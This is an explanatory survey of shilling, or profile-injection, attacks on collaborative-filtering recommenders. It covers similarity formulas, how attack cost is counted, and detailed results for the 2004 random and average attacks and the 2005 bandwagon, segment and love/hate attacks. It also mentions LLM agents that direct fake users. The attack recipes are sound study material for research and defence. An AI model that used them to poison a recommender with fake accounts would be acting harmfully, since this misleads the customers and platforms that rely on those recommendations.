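# Shilling attacks on collaborative-filtering recommenders: what they cost and how well they work

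## How fake profiles mislead collaborative filtering, and how the cost of an attack is counted

A recommender system picks from a large catalogue the few films, books or products that a person is likely to want. Many such systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's taste from the recorded behaviour of other users. Anyone who opens an account can add to that record and so can falsify it. In a shilling attack, also called profile injection or data poisoning, someone adds fake user profiles to the data so that the system recommends a chosen item more or less often. The attacker does not break into the software or alter any real user's history. Real customers who rate a product down in protest can also distort recommendations, but researchers do not count them as attackers because their accounts are genuine.

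Attackers usually have a commercial motive. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, pointed out that a producer gains when a system recommends its goods ahead of a competitor's, and noted that Sony Pictures had admitted in June 2001 to promoting films with quotations from invented critics. They also cited an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which users shifted their ratings towards the prediction on the screen, even when the experimenters had manipulated it. Fake profiles may therefore do further damage by leading real users to enter biased ratings.

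### From a table of ratings to a recommendation

Collaborative filtering starts from a matrix with one row for each user and one column for each item. A cell holds that user's rating of that item, typically one to five stars. Most cells are empty, and the system estimates the missing ratings. MovieLens 100K, a film dataset that many attack papers use, contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, which fill about 6% of the matrix. Product data are even sparser. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses ratings from the British review site Ciao, where 7,375 users had filled less than 0.04% of the cells.

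User-based nearest neighbours, the classic method, estimates a missing rating from the people whose past ratings most resemble the user's own. Resemblance usually means Pearson's correlation coefficient. For users $u$ and $v$, with $r_{u,i}$ for user $u$'s rating of item $i$ and $\bar r_u$ for that user's average rating, it is

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

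where the sums run over the items that both have rated. The result lies between −1 (opposite tastes) and 1 (tastes that rise and fall together). The system keeps the $k$ most similar users, a set $V$, and predicts

$$p_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v\in V}\mathrm{sim}(u,v)\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v\in V}|\mathrm{sim}(u,v)|}$$

The formula adds to the user's own average how far the neighbours' ratings of this item typically depart from their own averages, giving closer neighbours more weight. Subtracting the neighbours' averages corrects for people who rate everything generously. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) set $k$ at 20 and discarded neighbours with a similarity below 0.1.

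Item-based nearest neighbours works on columns instead of rows. Two items count as similar if the same users tend to rate both above, or both below, their personal averages:

$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j)=\frac{\sum_u (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_u (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_u (r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)^2}}$$

The prediction is then an average of the user's own ratings of the items $J$ most similar to the target, with the similarities as weights:

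$$p_{u,i}=\frac{\sum_{j\in J} r_{u,j}\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}{\sum_{j\in J}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}$$

A user-based system can take a fake profile as a neighbour and use its rating of the target item directly. An item-based system sums the real user's own ratings, so fake profiles can only change which items look alike, by adding entries to columns that also contain genuine ratings.

Matrix factorisation drops the neighbours altogether. It represents every user $u$ by a short list of numbers $P_u$ and every item $i$ by another list $Q_i$ of the same length. These lists are embeddings. The predicted rating is their inner product, $P_u\cdot Q_i$: multiply the lists entry by entry and add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a user's embedding is (2, 0.5). An item at (0.5, 1) scores 1.5 and an item at (2, 1) scores 4.5. Training chooses all the embeddings at once so that the products come close to the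 known ratings, by minimising

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}}(r_{u,i}-P_u\cdot Q_i)^2+\lambda\left(\|P\|^2+\|Q\|^2\right)$$

where the term with $\lambda$ keeps the numbers small, so that the model does not merely memorise its data. Fake users add their own terms to the sum. If they give top marks both to the target item and to items that many real users like, training can move the target's embedding towards those items. Every real user's score for the target depends on that one embedding, so the fake rows affect people who have no direct resemblance to them. Many newer recommenders replace the inner product with a neural network, but they still learn from the same open record.

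Early attack research dealt with star ratings, which researchers call explicit feedback. Shops and video sites now also use implicit feedback, meaning clicks, views and purchases. In the classification table in *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), all five rule-based attacks, from 2004 to 2007, use explicit ratings, while several of the later attacks use implicit data and target ranked lists. An attacker who fakes clicks chooses which items to click and how many, but has no star value to set. The cost of a fake entry also depends on the type of feedback. Wu and colleagues observe that most services require a purchase before a rating, whereas a click needs only an account.

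### Eve's book and Alice's prediction

Mobasher and colleagues illustrate the attack with an imaginary bookshop that uses the user-based method. Alice has rated some books and comes back for suggestions. Seven other genuine users have profiles in the system. Eve, an author, wants the shop to recommend her book, Item6, so she has inserted three fake profiles that each give it 5 stars.

*Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2006) gives the correlations for the same example. Among the genuine users, User6 correlates most strongly with Alice, at 0.94, and gave Item6 a 2. A system that relies on the single nearest neighbour therefore predicts a 2 for Alice and doesn't recommend the book. Eve's first fake profile correlates with Alice at 1.00, so it replaces User6 as the nearest neighbour. The prediction rises to 5, and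 the system recommends a book that Alice would probably dislike.

For simplicity, the example copies the neighbour's rating directly. With the correction for personal averages in the formula above, the ratings in the table give a prediction of 2.25 from User6 and 4.5 from the fake profile. Including more genuine neighbours weakens the attack further, so Eve has to create more accounts. Four genuine users have a correlation with Alice above 0.1, and together they give a prediction of about 2.5. Adding Eve's first profile to these four raises the prediction only to about 3.0, and adding all three of her profiles raises it to about 3.7.

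A perfect correlation is also easy to reach when there are only six books. Lam and Riedl note that practical systems scale down a correlation when two users have rated few of the same items. In such a system, a short fake profile may carry too little weight to become anyone's neighbour, so the attacker has to enter more ratings per account.

If the shop used the item-based method, imitating Alice's ratings would not be enough. Eve would need to know of a book that Alice and many similar readers like, here Item1, and rate both Item1 and Item6 highly in her fake profiles. This would make the two books' rating columns more similar, so Alice's high rating of Item1 would count in favour of Item6.

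### The parts of a fake profile

Most papers divide the items in a fake profile into four groups. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote or demote. In a push attack, the fake users give it a high rating, usually the maximum, so that the system recommends it more often. In a nuke attack, they give it a low rating so that the system recommends it less often.

Attackers choose selected items to link the fake profile to many real users or to a particular group of them. Bestsellers link it to many users, since a large share of customers will have rated them. Filler items make the profile look ordinary and increase its overlap with real ones. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the selected items the same in every fake profile and varies the filler items. The remaining items, nearly the whole catalogue in a large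 shop, stay unrated.

An attack method is then a rule for choosing the items in each group and their values. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) defines separate probability distributions for target, selected and filler items, and the attacker draws the fake interactions from them. The simplest methods have no selected items and treat everything except the target as filler. Some optimisation methods ignore these groups and compute the whole row together.

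### Measuring the effect

Prediction shift is the older measure. If $p_{u,i}$ is the predicted rating of target item $i$ for user $u$ before the attack and $p'_{u,i}$ the prediction afterwards, the shift averaged over the set $U$ of users tested is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}(p'_{u,i}-p_{u,i})$$

The shift is positive when a push succeeds and negative when a nuke succeeds. Williams and colleagues note that the average rating in MovieLens 100K is 3.6, so a shift of 1.4 raises an average film to the top of the five-point scale.

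A large shift does not guarantee a recommendation. As Mobasher and colleagues caution, the item may have started so low that even a big rise leaves it off the list, or the attack may have raised other items as well. Lam and Riedl make the same distinction from the customer's side: someone who reads only the first ten suggestions never sees what happened to the five-hundredth. The hit ratio addresses this by counting appearances in the list:

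$$\mathrm{HR@}K=\frac{\text{real users with the target item in their top } K}{\text{real users evaluated}}$$

It also works for clicks and purchases, where there may be no predicted star rating to shift, and has become the main measure in recent work. Some papers also measure how high the item ranks in the list.

Hit ratios from different papers are hard to compare because $K$ may be 10, 20 or 50 and catalogues differ in size. Ten films drawn at random from the 1,682 in MovieLens 100K would include a given film 0.6% of the time, while ten products drawn from Ciao's roughly 105,000 would include a given product about 0.01% of the time. An HR@10 of 1% is therefore about 1.7 times chance on MovieLens 100K and about 100 times chance on Ciao. The denominator can also differ, since some authors count all real users and others count only the group the attacker targeted.

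The injection ratio, or poisoning ratio, measures the size of an attack as the number of fake users divided by the number of real ones. It allows comparison between datasets but doesn't show the absolute effort. On MovieLens 100K, a ratio of 1% means about ten profiles. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *IndirectAD* that the same ratio means 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users, and they treat this number as the main reason people doubt that such attacks are practical.

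### Knowledge, execution and computation

Mobasher and colleagues split the cost of an attack into two parts. The first, knowledge cost, is the effort of gathering information about the system or its users, which they assume rises with the detail required. The average of all ratings on a site is a single number that an outsider can estimate or the site may publish. An attacker who needs the average rating of every item must find a separate number for each one. They judge it impractical to obtain a list of what each individual user likes.

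Execution cost is the effort of interacting with the system to enter the profiles and ratings. Mobasher and colleagues argue that it matters even when a program can fill in the forms, because a site can limit how fast anyone builds up profiles. An attack with a few short profiles is therefore still easier to carry out and harder to detect, they say, than one with many long ones. Mao and colleagues add the limits that platforms place on registrations from one device or internet address, and the money and labour needed to run many accounts. They also warn that an attacker who uses few accounts still faces bot detection and checks on the timing of activity.

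In 2004, a year before Mobasher and colleagues, Lam and Riedl drew up a longer list of costs. It includes the number of new users and ratings; the difficulty of interacting with the system, which rises if the site uses CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups); the knowledge required about the algorithm, users, items and ratings; and any other resources, including computational ones. Computational resources hardly mattered then, because attacks consisted of drawing random numbers. Computation cost, the machine time for training models or optimising profiles, now deserves its own heading because some later attacks train a complete recommender many times before they produce a single profile.

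These costs have no natural common unit. Lam and Riedl hoped for a cost-benefit analysis that would show whether an attack is economically worthwhile. In most experiments, researchers instead fix the number of accounts and the length of each profile, report the hit ratio, and describe the cost of the knowledge an attack requires only in words.

### What the attacker can see, and four ways to build a profile

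Three labels describe how much access an attacker has to the recommender. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model, including its parameters. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has part of the data, such as ratings collected from public pages, but not the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the recommendations. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022) use the terms similarly in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* and regard the white-box case as unrealistic but useful for finding out how bad an attack could be.

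Authors use the labels inconsistently. Cheng and colleagues reserve "grey-box" for attackers who know the algorithm but not its parameters. Mao and colleagues call their own attack black-box although it assumes access to part of the training data, which makes it grey-box in the sense used here. The black-box label is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge an attack requires unless one also checks what data the attacker holds.

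The methods themselves fall into four broad classes.

| Class | What it computes | What it needs to know | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Ratings from a fixed rule, such as random draws around an average; almost no machine time | Summary statistics of the ratings, or a list of items that are popular or that a certain group likes | Public information or part of the data |
| Gradient-based | The fake ratings that best serve a stated goal, found by repeated small changes in the direction that helps most | Rating data, plus either the victim's parameters or enough data to train a substitute model | White-box or grey-box |
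| Generative | Profiles from a neural network trained to imitate real users, sometimes with the attack goal built into the training | A sample of real profiles; in some versions also a substitute model | Mostly grey-box |
| Feedback-driven | A strategy that changes after each look at how the victim responds | The victim's recommendations or another visible response; in some versions also profiles from another site | Mostly black-box |

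The second class has a compact mathematical form, which Zhao and colleagues give for poisoning attacks in general. Write $R$ for the real data, $\hat R$ for the fake data and $\theta$ for the parameters of the recommender. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat R}\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(R,\theta)+\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(\hat R,\theta)\right]$$

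The inner problem, on the right, is the ordinary training of the recommender on real and fake data together. The outer problem adjusts the fake data to reduce $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$, which is small when the trained model ranks the target item high. Every change to the fake data changes the trained model, so an exact solution requires retraining after each step. Some attacks avoid this by holding the model's parameters fixed. According to Cheng and colleagues, that assumption can badly distort the estimate of the threat, while methods that treat both levels properly require substantial computation.

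The boundaries between the classes are loose. Zhao and colleagues count generative networks among the gradient-based methods, while Cheng and colleagues put them in a separate class and note that training them on large datasets can also take considerable time and resources. Attacks that use large language models have appeared since. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that directs a group of fake users according to feedback from the victim recommender, without any training. This suggests that an adaptive attack may not need much time or many resources to prepare, though it still has to act on the live system to get feedback.

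### The claimed trade-off

Wu and colleagues state the common view that simple attacks are easy to launch but weak, while sophisticated ones are powerful but costly. This is plausible, partly because simple attacks follow a rule that does not take the victim model into account, so they cannot adapt to it. Lin and colleagues likewise expect an attack to become more effective and more costly as it uses more profiles and longer ones.

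There are still reasons to treat the claim as a hypothesis. Lam and Riedl supposed that an attack tailored to one algorithm would need fewer resources for the same effect, but would require detailed knowledge. If they were right, an attack that requires more knowledge may need fewer resources, so attacks can't be ranked on a single scale. Mobasher and colleagues also already had a method that required little knowledge and worked against item-based systems, the segment attack. And an attack computed for one model may lose its advantage on another.

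The testable hypothesis is that, with the same victim, data and number of accounts and ratings, an attack that uses more knowledge or computation puts the target item in front of more real users. A simple rule that matches an optimised attack under those conditions would count against the hypothesis. An optimised attack that does better only because it used more accounts would also count against it, since the extra accounts might have helped the simple rule just as much.

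The nine cases that follow, from 2004 to 2026, each end with the same five points. Knowledge covers the data and model access the attack assumes. Accounts and ratings covers the number of fake users, the injection ratio and the length of each profile. Computation covers what the attacker has to train or optimise, with running times where reported. Effect is the prediction shift or hit ratio, with the victim model and dataset used to measure it.

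The fifth point is detection, the attempt to pick out fake profiles before the recommender trains on them. Two numbers measure a detector's success: precision, the share of flagged profiles that are fake, and recall, the share of fake profiles that it flags. Plain accuracy is no use here. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a detector that passes all 100 users as genuine is 95% accurate even though five of them are fake.

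## Random and average ratings against MovieLens, 2004

Lam and Riedl belonged to GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group that runs the film site MovieLens, and they tested their attacks on MovieLens data containing 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. O'Mahony and colleagues had already shown that fake users could raise or lower the predictions of a user-based system. Lam and Riedl wanted to know whether the item-based method would resist these attacks better, and whether a changed prediction also changes the list of recommendations a customer sees.

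The study consisted of 24 experiments, one for each combination of two algorithms (user-based and item-based neighbours), two ways of generating fake profiles, two aims (push and nuke) and three attack sizes. The attacks used 25, 50 or 100 fake users, or "bots", equal to between 0.3% and 1.3% of the real users. Each bot pushed or nuked all 22 target films at once. The films ranged from one with no ratings to one with 2,654.

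### How the bots rated the other films

Under the first rule, RandomBot, which later papers call the random attack, a bot draws its rating of each non-target film from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1. Those are the values for the whole dataset. The second rule, AverageBot or the average attack, keeps the standard deviation but centres the curve on each film's own average $\bar r_i$. For a bot $b$ and a film $i$:

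$$\text{RandomBot: } r_{b,i}\sim N(3.6,\,1.1^2)\qquad\text{AverageBot: } r_{b,i}\sim N(\bar r_i,\,1.1^2)$$

The average attack requires some 3,400 averages instead of one, but MovieLens displayed them and the Internet Movie Database published its own, so an attacker only had to collect them. Later researchers loosened the rules for both attacks. In *Re-scale AdaBoost for Attack Detection in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015), the attacker rates a random selection of items, and the average attack copies each item's standard deviation as well as its mean.

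A bot that matches each film's average rating resembles real users because Pearson's coefficient compares how two users' ratings depart from their personal averages. A RandomBot's departures are unrelated to the film, so its correlation with a real user is zero on average, but it still becomes some users' neighbour by chance. With 50 films in common, correlations between unrelated profiles have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so roughly a quarter of RandomBots would exceed the threshold of 0.1 that Lam and Riedl set for neighbours. An AverageBot rates well-liked films high and disliked films low, as most real users do. Suppose, for illustration, that the average ratings of the films a user has seen have a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, and the user's own ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1. The expected correlation with an AverageBot is then about 0.19, and most such bots exceed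 the threshold.

A correlation of 0.19 is modest, but a bot often competes with few genuine users to be chosen as a neighbour. Only users who have rated the target film can be neighbours when the system predicts a rating for it. Of the 22 target films, 11 had fewer than 100 ratings, so 100 bots outnumbered the genuine candidates for those films.

The bots rated the entire catalogue because Lam and Riedl's user-based system reduced the correlation between users who had few rated films in common. If two users shared $n$ films and $n$ was below 50, the system multiplied their correlation by $n/50$. A bot that has rated everything overlaps with each real user on every film that user has rated, so its correlations are reduced as little as possible.

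### Counting places in the top 40

Lam and Riedl measured prediction shift, but they also wanted a number that reflected what users see. MovieLens logs of 137,991 recommendation searches gave them a cut-off: the median search ended within the first 40 films. Their measure, expected top-N occupancy, is the average number of target films in a user's first $N$ recommendations. With $U$ for the users and $T$ for the set of target films,

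$$\mathrm{ExpTop}N=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\sum_{i\in T}\Pr(i\text{ is in the top }N\text{ for }u)$$

The probability that a film appears on a list is 1 or 0 unless predictions tie. If three films tie for the last two places, each counts as two-thirds of an appearance. For a single target film, the measure equals the hit ratio, and with 22 targets, dividing it by 22 gives the average hit ratio.

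Before any attack, a user's top 40 contained on average 0.57 target films under the user-based method and 0.24 under the item-based one. Drawing 40 films at random would give 0.26. The table shows how the attacks changed these figures.

| Victim | Rule | Bots | Push: shift | Push: top-40 places | Nuke: shift | Nuke: top-40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 25 | +0.499 | +711% | −0.422 | −39% |
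| User-based | Random | 50 | +0.671 | +1190% | −0.589 | −33% |
| User-based | Random | 100 | +0.830 | +1649% | −0.759 | −32% |
| User-based | Average | 25 | +1.032 | +1286% | −0.656 | −67% |
| User-based | Average | 50 | +1.189 | +1674% | −0.815 | −70% |
| User-based | Average | 100 | +1.300 | +1918% | −0.956 | −75% |
| Item-based | Random | 25 | +0.030 | +150% | +0.046 | +146% |
| Item-based | Random | 50 | +0.053 | +171% | +0.069 | +204% |
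| Item-based | Random | 100 | +0.069 | +229% | +0.092 | +333% |
| Item-based | Average | 25 | +0.363 | +158% | −0.332 | −33% |
| Item-based | Average | 50 | +0.426 | +154% | −0.354 | −54% |
| Item-based | Average | 100 | +0.471 | +117% | −0.361 | −71% |

### What the film averages were worth

Against the user-based method, 25 AverageBots raised predictions by 1.032, while 100 RandomBots raised them by only 0.830. Using public averages therefore helped the attack more than adding 75 accounts and about 255,000 ratings. Adding more AverageBots had diminishing returns, with 100 of them raising predictions by only 0.27 more than 25 did.

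Knowing the films' average ratings made less difference when measured by top-40 places. With 25 AverageBots, target films filled about 7.9 places in the average list, slightly more than with 50 RandomBots (7.4) but fewer than with 100 (10.0). By this measure, knowing the averages helped a little more than doubling the number of accounts. With 100 AverageBots, target films filled about 11.5 of the 40 places, and the average hit ratio rose from 2.6% to 52%.

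Mobasher and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller MovieLens 100K and called the random attack "not particularly effective". That is hard to reconcile with ten places out of 40, although Lam and Riedl's RandomBots benefited from having many little-known targets. The system's small neighbourhood doesn't explain RandomBots' result. A reviewer suspected that bots could easily crowd out good neighbours because the system used only 20, but when Lam and Riedl repeated some experiments with 500, the results hardly changed and the system was slightly easier to attack.

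### Why the order reversed on the item-based method

Every shift was much smaller against the item-based method. The most effective push, by 100 AverageBots, raised predictions by 0.471, slightly less than the weakest push against the user-based method. RandomBots always moved the average by less than 0.1 points.

The two rules probably differ here because of how item similarity is calculated. A pushing bot rates the target well above its own average. Other films it rates above that average become more similar to the target, and those it rates below become less similar. RandomBots rate films high or low by chance, so the effects largely cancel over many bots. AverageBots consistently give higher ratings to the films most people like, so the target comes to resemble well-liked films in general, and predictions rise a little for many users. To raise them a lot, an attacker would have to link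 the target to the particular films a user loves. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, likewise attribute the average attack's weakness to its ratings, which for any given item are nearly the same in every fake profile.

In top-40 places, however, 100 RandomBots beat 100 AverageBots. The RandomBots raised the number of target films in the average top-40 list from 0.24 to about 0.79, a rise of 229%, while the AverageBots raised it to about 0.52, a rise of 117%. Lam and Riedl do not explain the reversal, but a few large increases in predicted ratings can add more top-40 places than many small ones. The RandomBots' gain of 0.55 places, spread over 22 films, means that about one in 40 combinations of a user and a target film moved into the top 40. If those predictions rose by two points and the others did not change, the average shift would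 be only 0.05. AverageBots may lift many predictions from, say, 3.0 to 3.5, which leaves most of them far below the top of the list.

Despite the reversal, RandomBots aren't a dependable way to promote a film. When they gave the targets the lowest mark, top-40 appearances rose even more, by 333%. Lam and Riedl were unsure why, but in small examples they had found that an attack on one user's predictions can have the opposite effect on another's. If both a 5 and a 1 make a film appear more often, the gain probably comes from random disturbance of the item similarities and depends little on the mark. The more informed AverageBots at least moved the films in the intended direction. Lam and Riedl give one figure for each condition and no measure of spread, so small gaps such as 158% against 150% may be due to chance.

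A third measure, taken from O'Mahony and colleagues, is the share of target predictions that an attack fails to drive to the end of the scale. It would have hidden these results. By this measure, random and average nukes on the item-based method look equally successful, although one raised predictions and the other lowered them, because the method seldom predicts a 1 or a 5. Lam and Riedl recommend prediction shift for sites that display predicted ratings and top-N occupancy for sites that display lists, as most shops do.

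The experiment partly supports the hypothesis that attacks work better when the attacker knows more. Knowing the films' average ratings made attacks on the user-based method more effective at every attack size. Against the item-based method, it increased the prediction shift, but with 50 or 100 bots it did not get the pushed films recommended to more people. Both methods were nearest-neighbour systems, so newer models needed separate tests. These include RecAD, a common protocol published in 2023 for testing attacks that need few or many resources.

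### Which films were easy to push

The number of ratings a film already had largely determined how far 100 AverageBots could push it up user-based lists ($r^2=0.874$, where 1 would mean that the number of ratings fully accounted for the rise). Films with few ratings gained most. New releases have few ratings and sell at a premium, so they make attractive targets. Lam and Riedl had begun their study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films. They searched the site's ratings for signs of shilling and found none.

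Lam and Riedl advised having critics or trusted volunteers rate new items first. In a follow-up paper, *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems*, they pointed out that protecting privacy can conflict with preventing shilling. A site that stores as little as possible about each user could have so few ratings per item that every item becomes an easy target. But the attacker might also need to know more about the system, since the site could discard some of the fake ratings or restrict which items a new user may rate.

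### A third of the database, and almost no change in accuracy

Each bot rated all 3,404 films, about 25 times as many as the average real user, who had rated 134. A hundred bots therefore entered 340,400 ratings, a quarter of all the ratings in the combined database, although they made up only 1.3% of the accounts. Even 25 bots entered about 85,000. Lam and Riedl did not try to reduce the number of ratings, and later work showed that an average attack could succeed when bots rated only a small subset of the items.

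Despite this volume, no attack raised mean absolute error, the usual measure of a recommender's quality, by more than 0.023 points. The measure is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings in data held back from training. The 22 target films account for only 1% of the real ratings, so an extra error of a full point on each of those ratings would raise the overall figure by only 0.01. An operator who watches only this measure could miss an attack that fills more than a quarter of every user's top 40.

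Lam and Riedl had predicted that standard accuracy measures would not reveal an attack. They concluded that the evidence neither supported nor refuted this, because researchers comparing algorithms sometimes treat differences of a few hundredths as significant. Users were less likely to notice such differences, since MovieLens showed predictions only in half-point steps.

Lam and Riedl acknowledge that inspecting individual accounts would have exposed these bots at once, because hardly anyone rates thousands of films. Shorter profiles would remove that clue, and detection would then have to rely on patterns in the ratings. *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (Mehta, 2007) presents two statistical methods that look for such patterns without labelled examples of fake profiles, and reports high accuracy.

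### The five points

- Knowledge: the overall mean and spread of ratings for the random attack; the average of every film, available on public pages, for the average attack. Neither rule requires access to individual users' ratings or to the model.
- Accounts and ratings: 25 to 100 accounts, an injection ratio of 0.3% to 1.3%, with 3,404 ratings in each profile.
- Computation: one random draw per rating and no model to train, which is negligible on any computer.
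- Effect: for pushes with 100 bots on the MovieLens data, shifts of 0.830 (random) and 1.300 (average) against user-based neighbours, and 0.069 and 0.471 against item-based neighbours. The corresponding average hit ratios in the top 40 were about 45% and 52%, and 3.6% and 2.4%.
- Detection: easy from the length of the profiles, unreliable from overall accuracy. Lam and Riedl did not test a detector, so the experiment yields no precision or recall.

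## Bandwagon and segment attacks, which need less data, 2005

Lam and Riedl's bots rated every film, and the more effective of their two rules also required every film's average rating. In 2005 Mobasher, Burke and their colleagues at DePaul University in Chicago tried to design attacks that needed fewer ratings and less data. They also wanted one that worked on the item-based method, where random and average ratings had achieved little. They replaced rating statistics with common knowledge, such as which products are famous and which ones a certain kind of customer loves.

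### What each attack needs to know

The table lists the attacks the group studied, from most to least demanding. Each profile also gives the target item the highest rating.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Where to learn it | Other ratings in the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile copying | Complete profiles of real users | The site's own database | Exact copies of a real user's |
| Favourite-item | What each targeted user likes | That user's ratings | Top marks for the favourites, lowest for the rest |
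| Average | The average rating of each item used | Pages that display averages | Close to each item's average |
| Segment | A few items that one group likes | Genre lists, marketing data | Top marks for those items, lowest for the fillers |
| Bandwagon | A few bestsellers, and the overall average | Sales charts, and the site itself | Top marks for the bestsellers, fillers around the overall average |
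| Random | The overall average | The site itself, or an estimate | Around the overall average |

O'Mahony and colleagues used profile copying in 2004 to prove that fake users can destabilise collaborative filtering. Copying profiles keeps the analysis clean, but Mobasher and colleagues consider it the least practical attack because the attacker needs the database itself. In the favourite-item attack, the attacker needs to know only which items one person rated above their own average, but has to start again for the next person. Mobasher and colleagues treated this attack as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve by knowing people's tastes.

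The segment attack uses a whole group's favourites instead of one person's. Burke and colleagues first conceived it as a way to promote one product and demote its rivals at the same time, but they realised that a fake profile that gives low marks to popular romance novels no longer resembles a romance reader's. The version they tested gives the rivals top marks and promotes the target alongside them.

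The bandwagon attack uses bestsellers as its selected items because a few of them collect most of the ratings. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, used the five most-rated films in the dataset, including *Star Wars* and *Titanic*. He concedes that using the dataset to choose them is a form of inside knowledge, but he checked public box-office lists and found that an outsider would have picked similar titles.

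The ranking is rough at the lower end. A segment attack uses no rating statistics, since every filler item gets the lowest rating, and a horror writer could probably name five well-loved horror films from memory. Burke and colleagues also expected an attacker to choose the favourite-item attack only after learning that the system was item-based, perhaps through small trial attacks. Later tests showed that the favourite-item and segment attacks worked on user-based systems too, so the attacker did not need to find out which type the system was.

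### Fifty ratings per profile

The group tested the attacks on MovieLens 100K. They pushed 50 films one at a time and averaged the results over a sample of 50 users. In Williams's version of the test, 33 of the 50 films had 50 ratings or fewer. A 5% attack adds about 47 profiles, so for most of these films the fake raters roughly equalled or outnumbered the genuine ones.

Mobasher and colleagues found that an average attack on the user-based method could be just as successful when each profile rated only a small subset of the films. Williams got the best results from average-attack profiles that rated 3% of the catalogue, or about 50 films. With 5% fake users, this attack raised predictions by 1.7 points. The random attack worked best with twice as many fillers and raised predictions by slightly over 1.4 points. The average attack therefore required about 2,400 ratings in total, whereas Lam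 and Riedl's hundred bots had entered 340,400 on a larger site.

Short profiles greatly reduce the number of ratings an attacker must enter, but they reduce the knowledge needed by less. If each of 47 profiles draws its own random 3% of the films, together they cover about three-quarters of the catalogue, and the attacker needs an average rating for every film covered. The attacker needs far fewer averages only if the profiles reuse the same filler films, which would make the profiles look more alike.

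Short profiles also share few films with real users. The average user in this dataset has rated 106 films and would share about three with a profile of 50 random fillers. Correlations over three films are often close to 1 or −1, so a short profile can easily become someone's nearest neighbour in the DePaul group's system, which doesn't correct for small overlaps. Lam and Riedl's correction would reduce even a perfect correlation over three films to 0.06, too low to count if their system applied its threshold after the correction. Burke and colleagues anticipated the problem for the bandwagon attack, and advised that a practical version would need a longer list of popular items because working systems probably require a minimum overlap.

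Williams called the bandwagon attack, with five blockbusters and 3% filler, "quite comparable" to the average attack, although the average attack remained better. But with 5% fake users, the shifts from the average and random attacks differed by only about 0.3 points, so adding blockbusters to a random attack could not have increased the shift by much more than that. Either shift was enough to lift an average film to the top of the scale. Knowledge mattered more in smaller attacks, and with 1% fake users, Williams and colleagues found that the average attack produced a significantly larger shift than the random one.

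The attack that required the least knowledge was the most effective at demoting a film. In the love/hate attack, each fake user gives the target the lowest rating and a random 3% of the other films the highest, which requires no knowledge of the site. Williams found that it lowered user-based predictions more than attacks using random or average ratings did. One likely reason is that the predictions correct for each user's average rating. A love/hate profile averages about 4.9, so its 1 for the target is almost four stars below that average. With ordinary filler ratings, the gap would be about two and a half stars.

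Random ratings also demoted films more effectively than average ratings in Williams's test. Lam and Riedl had found the reverse at every attack size, so which attack works better may depend on the system or the choice of films.

### Why co-rating works on the item-based method

The bandwagon and average attacks did little against item-based nearest-neighbour recommenders. In Mobasher and colleagues' charts, neither attack raised predictions by more than 0.6 points, even with 15% fake users. Their hit ratios for lists of 50 films stayed at or below 3%, about the same as for 50 films drawn at random.

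An earlier version of the bookshop example, by Burke and colleagues, contains an attack that does work on this method. On a scale from 0 to 1, Alice has given Item1 a 1.0, Item3 and Item4 a 0.6 each, and Item2 a 0.2. Item1, her favourite, has a similarity of −0.78 to Eve's book, Item6, so the system leaves it out of the prediction.

Eve then adds five profiles that all give 1.0 to Item6 and to the three books that Alice likes. She varies the ratings of the other two books so that they do not follow the same pattern. Item1's similarity to Item6 rises to 0.77, and Item3's rises from 0.14 to 0.92. Under the item-based formula, with negative similarities left out, Alice's predicted rating of Eve's book rises from 0.54 to 0.77. Oddly, Item4's similarity falls from 0.38 to 0.11, although Eve rated it exactly as she rated Item1, and Burke and colleagues do not explain why.

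The segment attack increases the computed similarity between the target and the segment's items by giving every filler the lowest rating. The similarity formula includes a sum over users who rated both items. Each user adds the product of their two ratings' differences from their average rating. Suppose a fake profile gives 5s to the target and three horror films, and 1s to 50 fillers. Its average is 1.3, so its ratings for the target and each horror film are 3.7 above average, and it adds $3.7\times3.7\approx13.7$ to the sum for the target and each horror film. If the fillers averaged 3.6 instead, the profile's average would be 3.7 and it would add only $1.3\times1.3\approx1.7$. A genuine user who rates both films one star above their average adds 1.

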